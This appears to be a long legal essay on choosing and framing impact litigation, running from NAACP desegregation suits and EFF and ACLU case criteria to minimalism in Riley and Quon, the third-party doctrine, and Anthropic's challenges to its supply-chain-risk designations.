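Derrick Bell supervised school desegregation suits for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund before he became a law professor. In "Serving Two Masters" (1976), he argued that the lawyers put their own goal ahead of their clients' wishes. They pressed for racially balanced schools, which often meant busing children across a city, while many black parents cared more about the quality of teaching. In Boston, black community groups asked the judge for a plan that put education first, but the lawyers who nominally represented them kept seeking as much desegregation as possible. Bell thought the lawyers were listening too closely to the middle-class supporters who paid for the litigation and shared its ideals.

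Nathaniel Jones, the NAACP's general counsel, replied that it would be absurd to poll every black parent before suing, and that he had a duty to seek what the Supreme Court's decisions required. A local majority also cannot bargain away the constitutional rights of a child whose parents want an integrated school. These are good arguments against requiring a vote before a campaign starts, but they are weaker at the remedy stage, when a court has already found a violation and the people who have to live with the result disagree about what to do. Bell's better point was that nobody in the courtroom had to tell the judge about that disagreement.

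Tushnet notes that lawyers have a duty to make every argument that could achieve their client's goals, unless the client agrees to leave some out. In death penalty cases, this meant accepting any ground that would save the prisoner, even if it helped no one else. In one appeal, the lawyers hoped to establish that a state could not execute people for robbery, but the Supreme Court set the conviction aside because the trial judge had not checked that the defendant understood his guilty plea.

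The same problem would arise if a campaign group recruited a small AI supplier to challenge the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713. The group would want a ruling on what "manipulate" means, while the supplier might prefer a quiet deal that let it resume selling next month. The group should explain this conflict to the supplier before filing and assume that the supplier will take a deal if the Pentagon offers one.

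### What digital rights groups look for

Some campaign groups publish their criteria for choosing cases. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which has litigated over civil liberties and technology since 1990, lists four. The case should be likely to affect the law substantially, help far more people than the client, and fall within EFF's expertise. The client should be someone commercial lawyers are unlikely to serve, usually for lack of money. If a party on EFF's side can afford its own lawyers, EFF is more likely to file an amicus brief or just follow the case.

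EFF prefers disputes about what the law means to disputes about what happened. The ACLU of Oklahoma's page *Types of cases we litigate* gives three reasons for the same preference. A court that disbelieves the client may never reach the civil liberties question. A decision that depends on unusual facts helps few other people. Proving facts also takes time that a small staff does not have.

ACLU of DC's *Types of Cases we Litigate* is more explicit about the danger of losing. The group's lawyers compare the likelihood of making good law with the risk of making bad law, which correspond to R and A in the formula for deciding whether to sue. They also consider how clearly the case presents the issue, whether the client and witnesses are credible, and whether the case would go ahead without them. The last question matters a great deal because, if someone else will litigate anyway, the group cannot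 prevent a bad ruling by staying out and can only try to make a better one more likely.

After its involvement in the 2017 protests in Charlottesville, Virginia, where white supremacists marched, the national ACLU wrote guidelines for cases in which its own values conflict. Their fourteen factors include the chance of winning, the harm to relationships with allies, and whether another client could raise the same issue with less trouble. The guidelines also recommend considering public statements, informal advocacy or an amicus brief instead of representation. They sensibly let the people deciding choose how to weigh the factors, so an outsider cannot use the list to predict which cases the ACLU will take.

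The ACLU's choice of plaintiffs in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) shows how such criteria can help. The Communications Decency Act had made it a crime to send "indecent" or "patently offensive" material to minors over the internet. Commercial pornographers had an obvious reason to object, but the ACLU assembled twenty other plaintiffs, including groups that published information about AIDS, birth control and rape in prisons. It sued as soon as President Clinton signed the Act in 1996, and a second group of 27 plaintiffs, led by librarians, soon joined. The two sides agreed on most of the facts about how the internet worked, so the judges could focus on the law. When the Supreme Court struck down the main provisions, Justice John Paul Stevens used examples the plaintiffs had supplied, asking whether someone seriously discussing birth control or prison rape could be confident of complying with the Act.

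Ladar Levison went to court unprepared. In 2013 the FBI wanted to trace the communications of one customer of Lavabit, his small encrypted email service in Texas. When Levison resisted, the FBI demanded the encryption keys that protected all his customers. He came to an early hearing without a lawyer and objected in general terms that handing over the keys would expose everyone. The judge later fined him $5,000 a day for contempt, and he surrendered the keys and closed the business. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the tracing statutes did not authorise a demand for keys. In 2014 the Fourth Circuit refused to consider this argument because Levison had not clearly made it to the trial judge, and upheld the contempt finding.

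EFF and the ACLU both filed amicus briefs for Lavabit, but an outside group can rarely rescue an argument that the party itself failed to make. The court left an important question about encryption unanswered because of what one man had said, without legal help, in the first few weeks. An AI developer that receives an order late on a Friday may have good reasons to comply, as Anthropic did in June. If it might later sue, its lawyers should still write down every objection immediately and repeat each one at the first hearing.

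### Cases that nobody chose

Most American law on searches comes from criminal cases. People the government secretly monitors usually never find out, but prosecutors who want to use the evidence at trial generally have to reveal its source. The defendant can then ask the judge to exclude the evidence, which may end the prosecution. Defendants therefore have a strong motive to raise the constitutional question and a clear legal interest in the answer, and those who can't afford a lawyer get one at public expense.

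Campaign groups find it harder to start such cases themselves. The ACLU represented the plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance, and lost because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was monitoring them. Most groups also avoid criminal defense. ACLU of Oklahoma takes criminal cases only in limited instances, such as prosecutions of political demonstrators, and ACLU of Iowa prefers not to do "criminal defense work".

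The groups that care most about privacy law seldom control the cases that make it. The main Supreme Court disputes over records held by companies, from *Miller* and *Smith* in the 1970s to *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, all began as criminal prosecutions. The defendant may be unsympathetic and the facts messy, and the defence lawyer must take an acquittal on any ground available. A campaign group would be unlikely to choose a suspected bank robber as its client in a case about everyone's location privacy. The first important appellate ruling on police access to someone's chatbot conversations may well also come from a criminal prosecution.

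Groups can still join a case late. Tushnet credits conservative public interest lawyers with perfecting this tactic in their challenges to business regulation. They waited for a company with its own lawyers to sue, then offered prepared constitutional arguments or an amicus brief. Sometimes they took over a case once the Supreme Court had agreed to hear it. This saved them from paying for cases that came to nothing, although a local lawyer might resent losing what was probably their only chance to argue before the justices. The ACLU did something similar in *Carpenter*, which one of its lawyers argued at the Supreme Court.

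An amicus brief can also ask a court to leave a question undecided. In the 1960s, lawyers planning a campaign against the death penalty learned that a lawyer outside the campaign had already taken the issue of jury selection to the Supreme Court. He argued, among other things, that juries without opponents of capital punishment were more likely to convict. The campaigners thought the evidence for this was not ready, so they filed an amicus brief asking the Court to leave that argument for a later case. The request annoyed the lawyer, but the Court granted it.

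### The checklist and the designation cases

These criteria and failures suggest seven things to check before asking for a ruling. The table applies them to Anthropic's two cases.

| What to check | California, section 3252 | Washington, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, undisputed facts | Strong: two years of official praise, then punishment | Mixed: Claude had refused some government users' tasks |
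| A clean written record | Strong: officials put their hostility in posts and a memorandum | The same documents, but less useful under a broader statute |
| Standing, a concrete injury that a court can remedy | Clear: lost contracts | Clear: exclusion from defence work |
| Preserved arguments | Good, except on the President's powers | Good: statutory and constitutional claims from the first day |
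| A favourable court | Anthropic could sue at home | Congress allowed only one court |
| Timing | The government chose it | The government chose it, and an armed conflict was under way |
| Coordination with allies | Less important at trial level | Extensive |

Four technology trade associations observed in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that the Department had supported both designations with the same documents, or substantively identical ones. The two courts still disagreed about Hegseth's motive, so the written record mattered less than a litigator might hope, and much depended on which court read it.

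Anthropic had no say in which judges would hear the emergency motion. According to the D.C. Circuit's docket, the court first assigned it to Judges Wilkins, Katsas and Rao, and Judge Henderson had replaced Wilkins by the time the court refused to suspend the designation. Katsas and Rao, who later formed the majority, sat on both panels, so the result would probably have been the same if Wilkins had stayed.

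Anthropic could not do much about timing either. It filed both cases on the same day because it was losing business each week it was excluded. It had sixty days to file in the D.C. Circuit, so it could have waited until it had Lin's injunction, but the delay would probably not have helped. On the night Lin ruled, Anthropic sent the D.C. Circuit a letter about new legal authorities, presumably including her order, and 13 days later the judges still refused to suspend the designation.

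Its lawyers were careful to preserve their arguments. From the start, they challenged the section 4713 designation under both the statute and the Constitution. After Hegseth refused on 3 June to change his mind, they filed a second petition, apparently so that the refusal would be before the court too, and the judges combined the two. The exception was in California, where they argued their challenge to the President's authority only thinly.

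Only a supplier that the government has excluded can challenge an exclusion, and the Pentagon decides whom to exclude. In practice, Anthropic could only bring an imperfect case or not sue at all. A campaign group with a free choice would have picked a different supplier, perhaps one whose model had never refused an official's request, whose chief executive had not been arguing with the administration in the press, and whose case would reach the judges in peacetime.

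Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June export order, was in some respects a better plaintiff because it had no quarrel with the administration and raised a purely legal question. But it chose its court badly by suing in Washington, where *Changji* bound the judge. As a San Jose company, it could normally have sued the Commerce Department in northern California.

### What the amicus briefs could do

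Outside groups organised quickly. Anthropic's emergency motion reached the D.C. Circuit's docket at 11:15 p.m. on 11 March, and less than an hour and a half later a coalition led by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, asked permission to support it. Work on that filing had evidently begun in advance. Such coordination is normal, but the groups had to disclose whether a party had written or paid for their briefs. The ACLU and the trade associations both stated that none had.

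The D.C. Circuit also requires each group to certify that it needs a separate brief, which encourages the groups to divide the work. Former military officials wrote about defence, and investors about the effect on business. The trade associations explained how the designation reached companies outside the dispute. They wrote that, under the procurement rules, it applied to anything a contractor used in performing an affected contract. A firm that had built Claude into its software might have to re-engineer the product, and its lawyers were trying to work out from social media posts whether it had to.

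Anthropic could pay for excellent lawyers, so EFF followed its own criteria and joined a free speech brief with the libertarian Cato Institute and three other groups. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, wrote about surveillance. In their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), they promised the judges an account of how much data the government collects on Americans and what AI could extract from it. Anthropic's own lawyers had little room for this material, which helped to show that the company had been speaking about a matter of public concern.

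That argument carried some risk. To show why Anthropic's limits mattered, the two groups wrote that no federal statute stops agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. This could help the government, whose complaint was that Anthropic refused to allow lawful uses. A government lawyer could also quote the passage in a later privacy case, though the groups would answer that the Constitution may still forbid such purchases.

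The side with fifteen supporting briefs did not win against the side with one, and there is no sign that the majority was swayed by the difference. The briefs may help more on rehearing, since a full court deciding whether to take a case cares more than a panel does about how the case affects people who are not parties to it.

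## Deciding how much to ask the court to decide

A developer that challenges an exclusion order might argue that the official skipped a required step, that the statute does not cover its conduct, or that the order violates its freedom of speech. Winning on the skipped step may help one company for a few months, while winning on free speech may restrain the government for decades. Lawyers usually plead every argument they have but choose which ones to press, and the court can rule against them on each.

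### The case for deciding little, and the case against

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, wrote the best-known defence of minimalism, the practice of deciding no more than the case requires. *One Case at a Time* (1999) distinguishes the width of a ruling from its depth, which people often confuse. A narrow ruling settles little beyond the dispute at hand, while a wide one lays down a rule for many later disputes. A shallow ruling gives reasons that people with different philosophies can accept, while a deep one depends on a theory, such as one about why speech deserves protection. A ruling can be both wide and shallow, since judges can, for example, require a warrant for every phone search without agreeing on what privacy is.

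Sunstein worried most about the harm a mistaken ruling could do. Judges see one set of facts, hear mainly from two parties, and may understand little about a new technology. A mistake in a broad ruling spreads to every similar dispute, while a mistake in a narrow one harms few people and a later court can work around it. He also wanted to leave room for legislatures to decide, because they can gather more information and are accountable to voters. He approved of the caution in Justice Stephen Breyer's lead opinion in *Denver Area* (1996), a Supreme Court case about indecent programmes on cable television. The opinion declined to choose one general test while the industry was changing so fast.

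Justice Anthony Kennedy objected in the same case that settled standards give speakers fair warning of how courts will treat them. Justice Antonin Scalia had made the broader argument in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989). The Supreme Court can hear only a tiny share of the cases that raise any given question, so if it decides each one by weighing all the circumstances, lower courts will treat similar people differently and nobody will be able to predict the result. A company with a large legal department can manage that uncertainty, but a start-up that cannot afford a lawsuit needs to know the rule before it acts. If the rule is unclear, the start-up may give up something it was entitled to do.

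Sunstein accepted much of this. He thought wide rulings made sense when people needed to plan and the judges were confident of the answer. In later essays he conceded that narrow rulings can shift the burden of deciding to lower courts and the public. The disagreement is therefore largely about when judges know enough to lay down a rule.

A litigant must also allow for not knowing which side the rule will favour. In the earlier invented example, the developer gains $5 million by winning and loses $5 million by losing, and the case costs $0.5 million. Suppose a narrow argument would also set a good precedent worth $2 million if it won or a bad one costing $4 million if it lost, and a wide argument would raise those figures to $10 million and $20 million. If the developer has a 75 percent chance of winning with either argument, the narrow one is worth $2.5 million on average and the wide one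 $4.5 million. But judges are usually more reluctant to accept a wide argument. If making it cuts the chance of winning to 65 percent, it is worth only $0.5 million. The developer should make the wide argument only if doing so lowers its chance of winning by less than five percentage points.

### New technology in the Supreme Court

Jeff Quon, a police sergeant in Ontario, California, kept exceeding the monthly limit on his work pager. His lieutenant had told officers he would not check their messages if they paid the extra charges. In 2002 the police chief ordered an audit to find out whether the limit was too low. The audit turned up sexually explicit messages, and Quon argued that reading them was an unconstitutional search.

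In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the city. It assumed that Quon could expect privacy in his messages but held that the audit was reasonable because the city had a legitimate reason for it and had looked at only two months of transcripts. Kennedy, now writing for the Court, warned that the judiciary "risks error by elaborating too fully" on a technology whose place in society was still unclear. Scalia agreed with the result but called changing times "a feeble excuse for disregard of duty".

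*Quon* left lower courts without an answer. In March 2010 the Eleventh Circuit, based in Atlanta, had ruled that people lose their constitutional privacy in emails held by a provider. A month after *Quon* it withdrew that opinion and left the question open. That December the Sixth Circuit, based in Cincinnati, held that the Constitution does protect the contents of emails. The Supreme Court's caution helped remove a precedent that was bad for privacy, but it left email users' rights dependent on where they lived.

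Four years later the Court took the opposite approach. Police in San Diego had stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration, arrested him over guns they found in the car, and searched his smartphone for evidence of gang membership. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Court had to decide whether the old rule allowing officers to search an arrested person's pockets also covered the data on a phone. The government offered several compromises, such as letting officers read only the call log, or only information they could have found on paper before phones existed. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected these because officers would struggle to apply them, and told police to "get a warrant" before searching a phone.

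*Riley* is a broad ruling with limits. Officers can still search a phone without a warrant in an emergency, and the Court did not say what border agents may do. Appeals courts have since disagreed about how much suspicion an agent needs before searching a traveller's phone. But people arrested away from the border gained a clear protection without having to hire a lawyer first. The Court could reasonably be more confident than in *Quon* because most adults by then carried a smartphone and the judges knew what was on one.

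In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the litigants asked for too much. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large social media companies could remove or demote posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, brought facial challenges, which attack a law in all or most of its applications. An as-applied challenge attacks only one application. Appeals courts had disagreed about whether the laws violated the companies' freedom of speech.

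The Supreme Court set aside both decisions and sent the cases back. Under its test for facial challenges to speech laws, a court must identify everything the law covers and compare the unconstitutional applications with the constitutional ones. The parties had argued mostly about Facebook's news feed and YouTube's home page, and nobody had worked out whether the laws also covered direct messages, email or payment services. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that NetChoice had made its cases harder to win by choosing facial challenges.

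In *Moody v. NetChoice*, Justice Elena Kagan explained that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that Texas could not interfere merely to create a better balance of opinions. Justice Samuel Alito dismissed this part as dictum, but it still helps platforms because lower courts tend to follow such passages. NetChoice did not get a final ruling, however, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit sent the Texas case back to the trial judge to gather the missing facts. The Ninth Circuit had already relied on *Moody* that August, when it upheld part of an injunction NetChoice had won against a California law on children's online privacy and cancelled the rest.

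A developer challenging a state AI law would have the same difficulty, since one statute might cover chatbots, hiring software and coding agents. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also asked in *Moody* whether a person with free speech rights has made an expressive choice at all if a platform hands moderation to an AI system. A judge would have much less to speculate about if the developer challenged only one application of the law and presented evidence of how it controls the model involved.

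*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) was a narrow ruling with severe consequences for the company. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. TikTok argued that the law violated its freedom of speech and that of its users. The Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January and unanimously rejected the challenge a week later, two days before the ban took effect. It assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech, but upheld it because of the risk that China would collect data on 170 million Americans. The justices stressed the "inherent narrowness" of their holding, which depended on TikTok's size, its data collection and its exposure to a foreign adversary.

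President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, and a new joint venture took control of the American business in January 2026. The narrow wording did not help ByteDance, but it means that a government lawyer who cites *TikTok* against an American developer has to explain why a case about a foreign adversary's access to data applies.

### Facial recognition in Britain

South Wales Police began testing live facial recognition in 2017. Cameras scanned people in public places, and software compared their faces with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, believed the cameras had scanned him while he was shopping and again at a protest outside an arms fair. Supported by the campaign group Liberty, he asked the courts to declare this use unlawful. He lost in the High Court and appealed on five grounds to the Court of Appeal, which gave judgment in August 2020.

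Bridges won on three grounds. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the interference with his private life was not "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires. The force's data protection assessment was defective because the force wrongly assumed there was no such interference. The force also breached its equality duty by not doing enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

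Bridges lost on a technical complaint about another data protection document, because the relevant statute had not been in force when the cameras scanned him. He also lost on his broadest argument, proportionality, the argument that the intrusion was too great for the benefit. The judges did not need to address it once he had won on the first, narrower ground, but they did because both sides had argued it fully. They remarked, unhelpfully, that the effect on Bridges was negligible and that the same effect on thousands of other people did not change the balance.

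The successful grounds all concerned defects that the police could repair. South Wales Police did not appeal. It rewrote its policies and resumed using facial recognition, and the College of Policing issued national guidance in 2022. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested software used by the South Wales and London forces and found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups at the recommended setting. At lower settings the software wrongly matched black people more often. Bridges's case gave the police strong reasons to test the technology and to write down who could go on a watchlist.

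Later challengers have had to attack better rules. In January 2026 the High Court heard a claim by Shaun Thompson, whom the Metropolitan Police's cameras had misidentified, and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch. They argued that the force's policy still left officers too free to choose where to use the cameras. That is harder to argue against a detailed published policy than against the sparse rules of 2017. *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) succeeded in the European Court of Human Rights on very different facts. Moscow police had used facial recognition to find a man who had staged a peaceful solo protest on the metro. In Britain, the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025, which is roughly what Sunstein would hope for after a narrow ruling.

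### The ladder of grounds

American judges normally prefer to decide a case without ruling on a constitutional question. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in *Ashwander v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1936) that if a court can decide a case on either constitutional or statutory grounds, it should use only the statutory ones. A challenger can therefore present its grounds in order, starting with the narrowest.

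| Ground | What a win settles | What a loss settles |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty procedure, such as no notice | The agency must follow the right steps, after which it may reach the same decision | That these steps were enough, or that the mistake made no difference |
| Weak evidence or reasons | The agency must justify the decision properly or drop it | That judges will accept similar evidence next time |
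| Meaning of the statute | The agency lacks the power it claimed, unless Congress grants it | The agency has the power against everyone in the same position, unless Congress removes it |
| Constitutional right | Neither the agency nor Congress can override the right | The Constitution gives no protection, though Congress still can |

Congress cannot undo a constitutional ruling, but it can pass a law granting a protection that the Supreme Court has refused to find in the Constitution. After the Court allowed police to search a student newspaper's office in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), Congress restricted such searches by statute in 1980. A constitutional loss is hardest to repair when it also confirms that the government has a power Congress cannot take away.

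A win on narrow grounds can still be decisive if the government is short of time. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found that officials had given a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. It did not hold the question itself unlawful, so the department could in principle have tried again with an honest explanation. But the forms had to be printed soon, and the administration gave up. An AI developer might benefit in the same way if an agency's order would be pointless after a few months, for example because rival models are about to catch up.

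Rulings on the same rung can differ in breadth. *Riley* and *TikTok* both concerned constitutional rights, but *Riley* set a rule for every police force, while the ruling in *TikTok* was confined to a single company. A challenger therefore has to consider separately how a judge might word the ruling.

### The two designation rulings on the ladder

In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on every rung. She took the constitutional claims first, the reverse of Brandeis's order.

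The court had a good reason to reach at least one of the constitutional claims. The statutory claims could overturn Hegseth's directive and the designation, but not the President's order to every agency. Lin's ruling against the other agencies depended on her finding that the order was retaliatory and denied due process. She cancelled the designation and also issued an injunction, because cancellation alone would not stop agencies from carrying out the President's order again or retaliating in some new way. Without a constitutional claim, Anthropic could have won the statutory argument and still been unable to sell to most of the government.

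On the second rung, Lin relied on how the Department's explanation had changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. His next statement, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the danger of future updates. Lin cited the census case in concluding that the reasons appeared to be a pretext. Few other suppliers will be able to use this part of her ruling, because it depends so heavily on one set of documents.

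Ruling on so many grounds protected the judgment against an appeal. Under a test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the government has more freedom to restrict speech by its employees and contractors than by the public. Lin held that the test did not apply because the measures went far beyond ending a contract, and that Anthropic would win even if it did apply. The Ninth Circuit had recently rejected a retaliation claim by federal employees' unions against another presidential order, finding that the order had a genuine basis in national security. Lin distinguished that case, but an appeals panel might not have. If the panel had rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim too, the designation could still have been struck down on the statutory ground, but the agencies might have been free to repeat the wider ban after giving Anthropic a hearing.

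Lin was more restrained within each ground. She did not decide whether the government had discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint, whether the company had a property right in its contracts, or whether the part of Hegseth's post that ordered the designation was itself a final decision, which she called a close question. Her due process ruling did not reject section 3252 as a whole. She accepted that the Department could often designate a hostile foreign supplier without warning, but relied on Anthropic being an American company with substantial federal business and on the government having shown no emergency. Even the claim Anthropic lost did little damage, because Lin held only that the company had not shown that the President lacked authority for his order, without deciding that he had it.

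The D.C. Circuit majority was cautious on different points. In April, the panel refused to suspend the section 4713 designation and called what counts as a supply chain risk, and what counts as urgent, "novel and difficult questions", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In September, the majority avoided deciding what counts as urgent under the statute by holding that any mistake over notice was harmless. It also tied its constitutional rulings to the facts. Bot Mutiny recounts that the majority rejected the due process claim because the need to move quickly justified a hearing after the exclusion, and rejected the free speech claim because of its finding about the Department's motive.

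The majority answered the first question very broadly, saying that a supplier can "manipulate" its product without any bad motive. That answer is part of the holding, because the judges accepted that Anthropic meant well and so could not have ruled against the company without it. The D.C. Circuit also described how Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Even those refusals seem to count as manipulation under the majority's definition.

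According to CCIA, Henderson's dissent addressed only the meaning of the statute, which was enough for her to side with Anthropic. She pointed out that under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce its restrictions presents "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

Other suppliers can still argue that the decision depended on its facts. The majority relied partly on Claude's refusals and on the dispute over a military operation. A developer with neither in its history could say that its case lacks the evidence that made exclusion necessary. But that argument concerns the second rung, where judges defer most to officials on national security, so it protects a supplier much less than a narrow definition would have.

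### What Anthropic could have asked for instead

Anthropic's petition to the D.C. Circuit included procedural, evidentiary, statutory and constitutional claims. If it had argued only that the Department failed to give notice before acting, the panel would probably have left "manipulate" undefined, and other suppliers could still have argued that openly stated limits are not sabotage. American courts normally decide the questions the parties raise, and in *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020) the Supreme Court reversed an appeals court for substituting a question of its own.

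But even if Anthropic had won on notice alone, Claude might have stayed excluded while Hegseth held a hearing and reached the same conclusion. Anthropic would also have given up its best chance to show that the Department had no power to exclude it at all. A company losing defence business could hardly be expected to do that to benefit its competitors.

A better narrow argument was that exclusion was unnecessary, because the Department could have used ordinary procurement to stop buying Claude. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* reported that the judges pressed both sides on this point at oral argument in May. Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach". If Anthropic had won on necessity, the court could have cancelled the exclusion without defining "manipulate", and a loss would have depended largely on the Department's evidence. The majority accepted Hegseth's wish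 for a clean break, so Anthropic would probably still have lost if it had argued only necessity, but that loss would have harmed everyone else less.

Putting necessity first would not have guaranteed a narrow loss, because a court must reject all of a challenger's arguments to rule for the government. The order of the arguments therefore helps a challenger control what a win settles but gives it little control over what a loss settles. Michael had claimed in his memorandum that Anthropic's restrictions themselves met section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk, and the Department used essentially the same documents for both designations. Anthropic could keep the definition out of the case only by abandoning its objection to that claim.

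Anthropic would have taken an even greater risk by seeking a broader ruling that the Constitution protects a developer's right to build ethical limits into a model sold to the military. Courts might one day accept some version of that claim, and a win would have helped every developer. But the judges had already shown in April that they were reluctant to manage military purchasing during a conflict, and a broad constitutional defeat could have weakened developers' arguments in disputes unrelated to defence. Instead, Anthropic lost its constitutional claims on findings about motive and urgency that another supplier can contest on its own facts.

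The petition of 13 October lets the court reduce the damage without changing who wins. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic asked for rehearing by the original panel as well as by the full court. The panel could amend its opinion, as the Eleventh Circuit did after *Quon*, and confine its definition to suppliers whose restrictions have already disrupted government work. Anthropic would still be excluded, so it has reason to press for a complete reversal. Other suppliers would benefit considerably from the narrower definition and could request it as an alternative in their amicus briefs.

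## Counting the cost of a loss: the third-party doctrine

The harm a lost case does as precedent, A in the formula for deciding whether to sue, is hard to estimate beforehand, but two losses from the 1970s are old enough to measure. In those criminal cases, the Supreme Court ruled that people lose constitutional privacy protection for information they give to a company. This rule, called the third-party doctrine, still applies, though the Court has made exceptions since 2018. It created much of the gap in the law that Anthropic's restriction on surveillance was meant to cover.

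The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant to conduct a search. To get one, they must show a judge probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what they may look for. If a court decides that no search took place, the Amendment gives no protection, and police need only meet whatever requirements a statute sets. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which agents had attached a listening device to a public phone booth, the main test for a search has been whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

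### Miller's bank and Smith's telephone

In January 1973, firemen at a burning Georgia warehouse rented by Mitch Miller found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey. Treasury agents presented subpoenas to his two banks, which let them copy his records without telling him. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Miller* (1976), the records gave investigators "one or two" leads, and prosecutors showed some of his checks to the jury.

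An appeals court ruled the evidence inadmissible because the subpoenas were defective. A prosecutor had issued them instead of a court, for a day when the grand jury was not sitting. The government gave the Supreme Court three reasons to reverse: Miller had no constitutional interest in the records, the subpoenas were valid, and excluding the evidence was the wrong remedy. The justices voted seven to two to accept the first and broadest reason, and did not consider the others. If they had ruled only that the subpoenas were valid, prosecutors could have used the same evidence and other bank customers' rights would have remained undecided.

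Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the records belonged to the banks and that Miller could not claim to own or possess them. Checks were commercial documents, not confidential messages, and Miller had voluntarily exposed them to bank employees. A depositor "takes the risk" that the bank will pass on what it learns, even if he trusted it not to. Powell reached this conclusion even though a 1970 federal law had required the banks to keep the records.

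The second case began when a man robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore in March 1976 and then made threatening and obscene calls to her. Police traced a car near her home to Michael Lee Smith. At their request, and without a warrant or court order, the phone company installed a pen register, a device that records the numbers someone dials. It recorded a call to McDonough that same day. Two days later she picked Smith out of a line-up.

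In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court found, by five votes to three, that no search had taken place. Justice Harry Blackmun doubted that callers expected the numbers they dialled to stay secret, since they saw long-distance calls listed on their bills. Even if Smith did expect secrecy, he had voluntarily given the number to the phone company. Blackmun compared the automatic exchange to a human operator, and Smith had conceded that he would have no claim if an operator had connected the call. The device also revealed very little, since it did not pick up any conversation or even show whether anyone had answered.

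Justice Potter Stewart replied in dissent that a list of phone numbers could reveal "the most intimate details of a person's life". EFF's *Smith v. Maryland Turns 35, Its Health's Declining* (2014) called his dissent ahead of its time. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that people who cannot manage without a telephone do not choose the risk of using one. He added that if privacy depended on which risks people knew about, the government could end it by announcing that it would open letters at random.

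Powell took no part in *Smith*. If one justice in the majority had joined the dissenters, the tie would have left Smith's conviction in place without setting a national precedent.

### How the rule grew

Police had monitored Smith's line for about two days, but Blackmun's reasoning applied to any information a customer gave a company in the ordinary course of business, regardless of how long the monitoring lasted. By the 2000s, customers were giving companies a great deal of information. In *United States v. Forrester* (2008), the Ninth Circuit let investigators collect the addresses on a suspect's emails and the internet addresses of the sites he visited, because these resembled dialled numbers. Other courts applied the rule to the names of internet account holders and to phone companies' records of customers' locations. Government lawyers could argue that files on a cloud company's servers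 were no different from Miller's checks. According to *The Third Party Exception* (2014), the government has access to much private information because of this doctrine.

The largest extension of the doctrine was secret. From 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves national security surveillance in closed hearings, ordered phone companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) daily records of millions of Americans' calls. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, disclosed the programme in June 2013. In an opinion published that September, a judge of the court relied on *Smith*, reasoning that if one caller had no constitutional interest in the numbers dialled, collecting everyone's numbers could not create one.

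Two trial judges then reached opposite conclusions within a fortnight. Judge Richard Leon in Washington thought the programme was too unlike a pen register on one man's line for *Smith* to settle the matter, but Judge William Pauley in New York thought *Smith* did settle it.

The third-party doctrine became more valuable to the government for decades because people gave companies more information every year. Landes and Posner's model, in which precedents lose value every year, does not fit this history. In the earlier example, a rule worth $1 million in its first year was worth about $10 million in total if it lost 5 percent of its value annually. At the same discount rate, a bad rule that does $1 million of harm in its first year, with the harm growing by 3 percent a year for fifty years, does about $31 million of harm in total. A developer estimating A should therefore consider whether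 whatever the rule covers is becoming more common. The D.C. Circuit's definition of "manipulate", for example, covers models that refuse requests, and the government is likely to buy more such models.

### What Congress and the Sixth Circuit did about it

Congress took about two and a half years to respond to *Miller*. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 generally requires federal agencies to tell customers before obtaining their bank records, so that customers can object in court. But the Act exempts grand jury subpoenas, the kind agents had used against Miller, so it would not have helped him. A customer can sue an agency that breaks the Act but cannot use the violation to keep the records out of a trial.

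Congress took seven years to respond to *Smith*. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA) required a court order for a pen register, but a judge has to grant the order if a government lawyer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to an investigation. The judge does not check whether that is true. ECPA gave the contents of recent emails much more protection, requiring police to get a warrant for those a provider had stored for 180 days or less. Congress assumed that people would soon download or delete their messages, so it let police obtain older ones with a subpoena or a lesser court order.

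While investigating the supplement seller Steven Warshak for fraud, the government obtained about 27,000 of his emails from his internet provider without a warrant. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that this violated the Fourth Amendment, and that ECPA was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed such searches. The court distinguished *Miller*, reasoning that a bank uses a customer's checks in its own business, while an email provider, like the post office, only carries messages to someone else. The ruling did not help Warshak, because the good-faith exception lets prosecutors use the results of an illegal search if officers reasonably relied on a warrant or on existing law.

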